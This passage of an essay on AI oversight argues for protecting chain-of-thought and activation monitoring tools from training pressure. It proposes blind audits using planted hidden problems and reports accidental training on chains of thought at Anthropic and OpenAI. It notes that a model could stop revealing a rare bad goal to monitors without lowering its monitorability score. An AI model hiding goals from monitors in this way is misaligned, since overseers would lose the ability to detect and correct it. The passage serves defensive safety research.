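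Developers may need such tools more as models improve. In September 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quoted Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as saying that alignment audits were "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability. This strengthens the case for protecting tools that don't work well yet, because training could make a model's internals harder to interpret before researchers have built a good detector.

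Blind audits would provide the best evidence of how useful tools for inspecting model internals are. Researchers could plant a hidden problem in some models and have two groups of auditors look for it, with only one group allowed to inspect internals. If that group found problems that the other missed, without raising more false alarms, the tools would be worth protecting. Repeating the audit after training on internals would show how much of the tools' value had been lost.

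### What developers say they do

Developers' public statements are clearest about chains of thought. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that, all else equal, companies not train chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that they publish tests of how well their models' reasoning can be monitored. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 refers to a practice of not training on the model's chain of thought.

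Companies have found it difficult to avoid training on chains of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed chains of thought to a training signal in several Claude models. Two separate errors affected Opus 4.6. OpenAI disclosed a similar accident. According to Redwood Research's review of that disclosure, OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The reviewer also pointed out that a model could learn to stop mentioning one rare kind of bad goal without changing its average monitorability score. A rule against training on internals would need safeguards against similar accidents.

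The public record on activations mostly concerns monitoring. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) covers large-scale monitoring of internal activations on reinforcement learning transcripts, and its accompanying *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discusses the risk of "contamination or 'Goodharting'" in training. A developer can monitor activations without rewarding a model for them, so this doesn't reveal whether Anthropic trains on probe scores or confidence signals. But if a developer changes its training tasks in response to monitoring results, it is already applying the kind of indirect pressure that Mowshowitz warned about.
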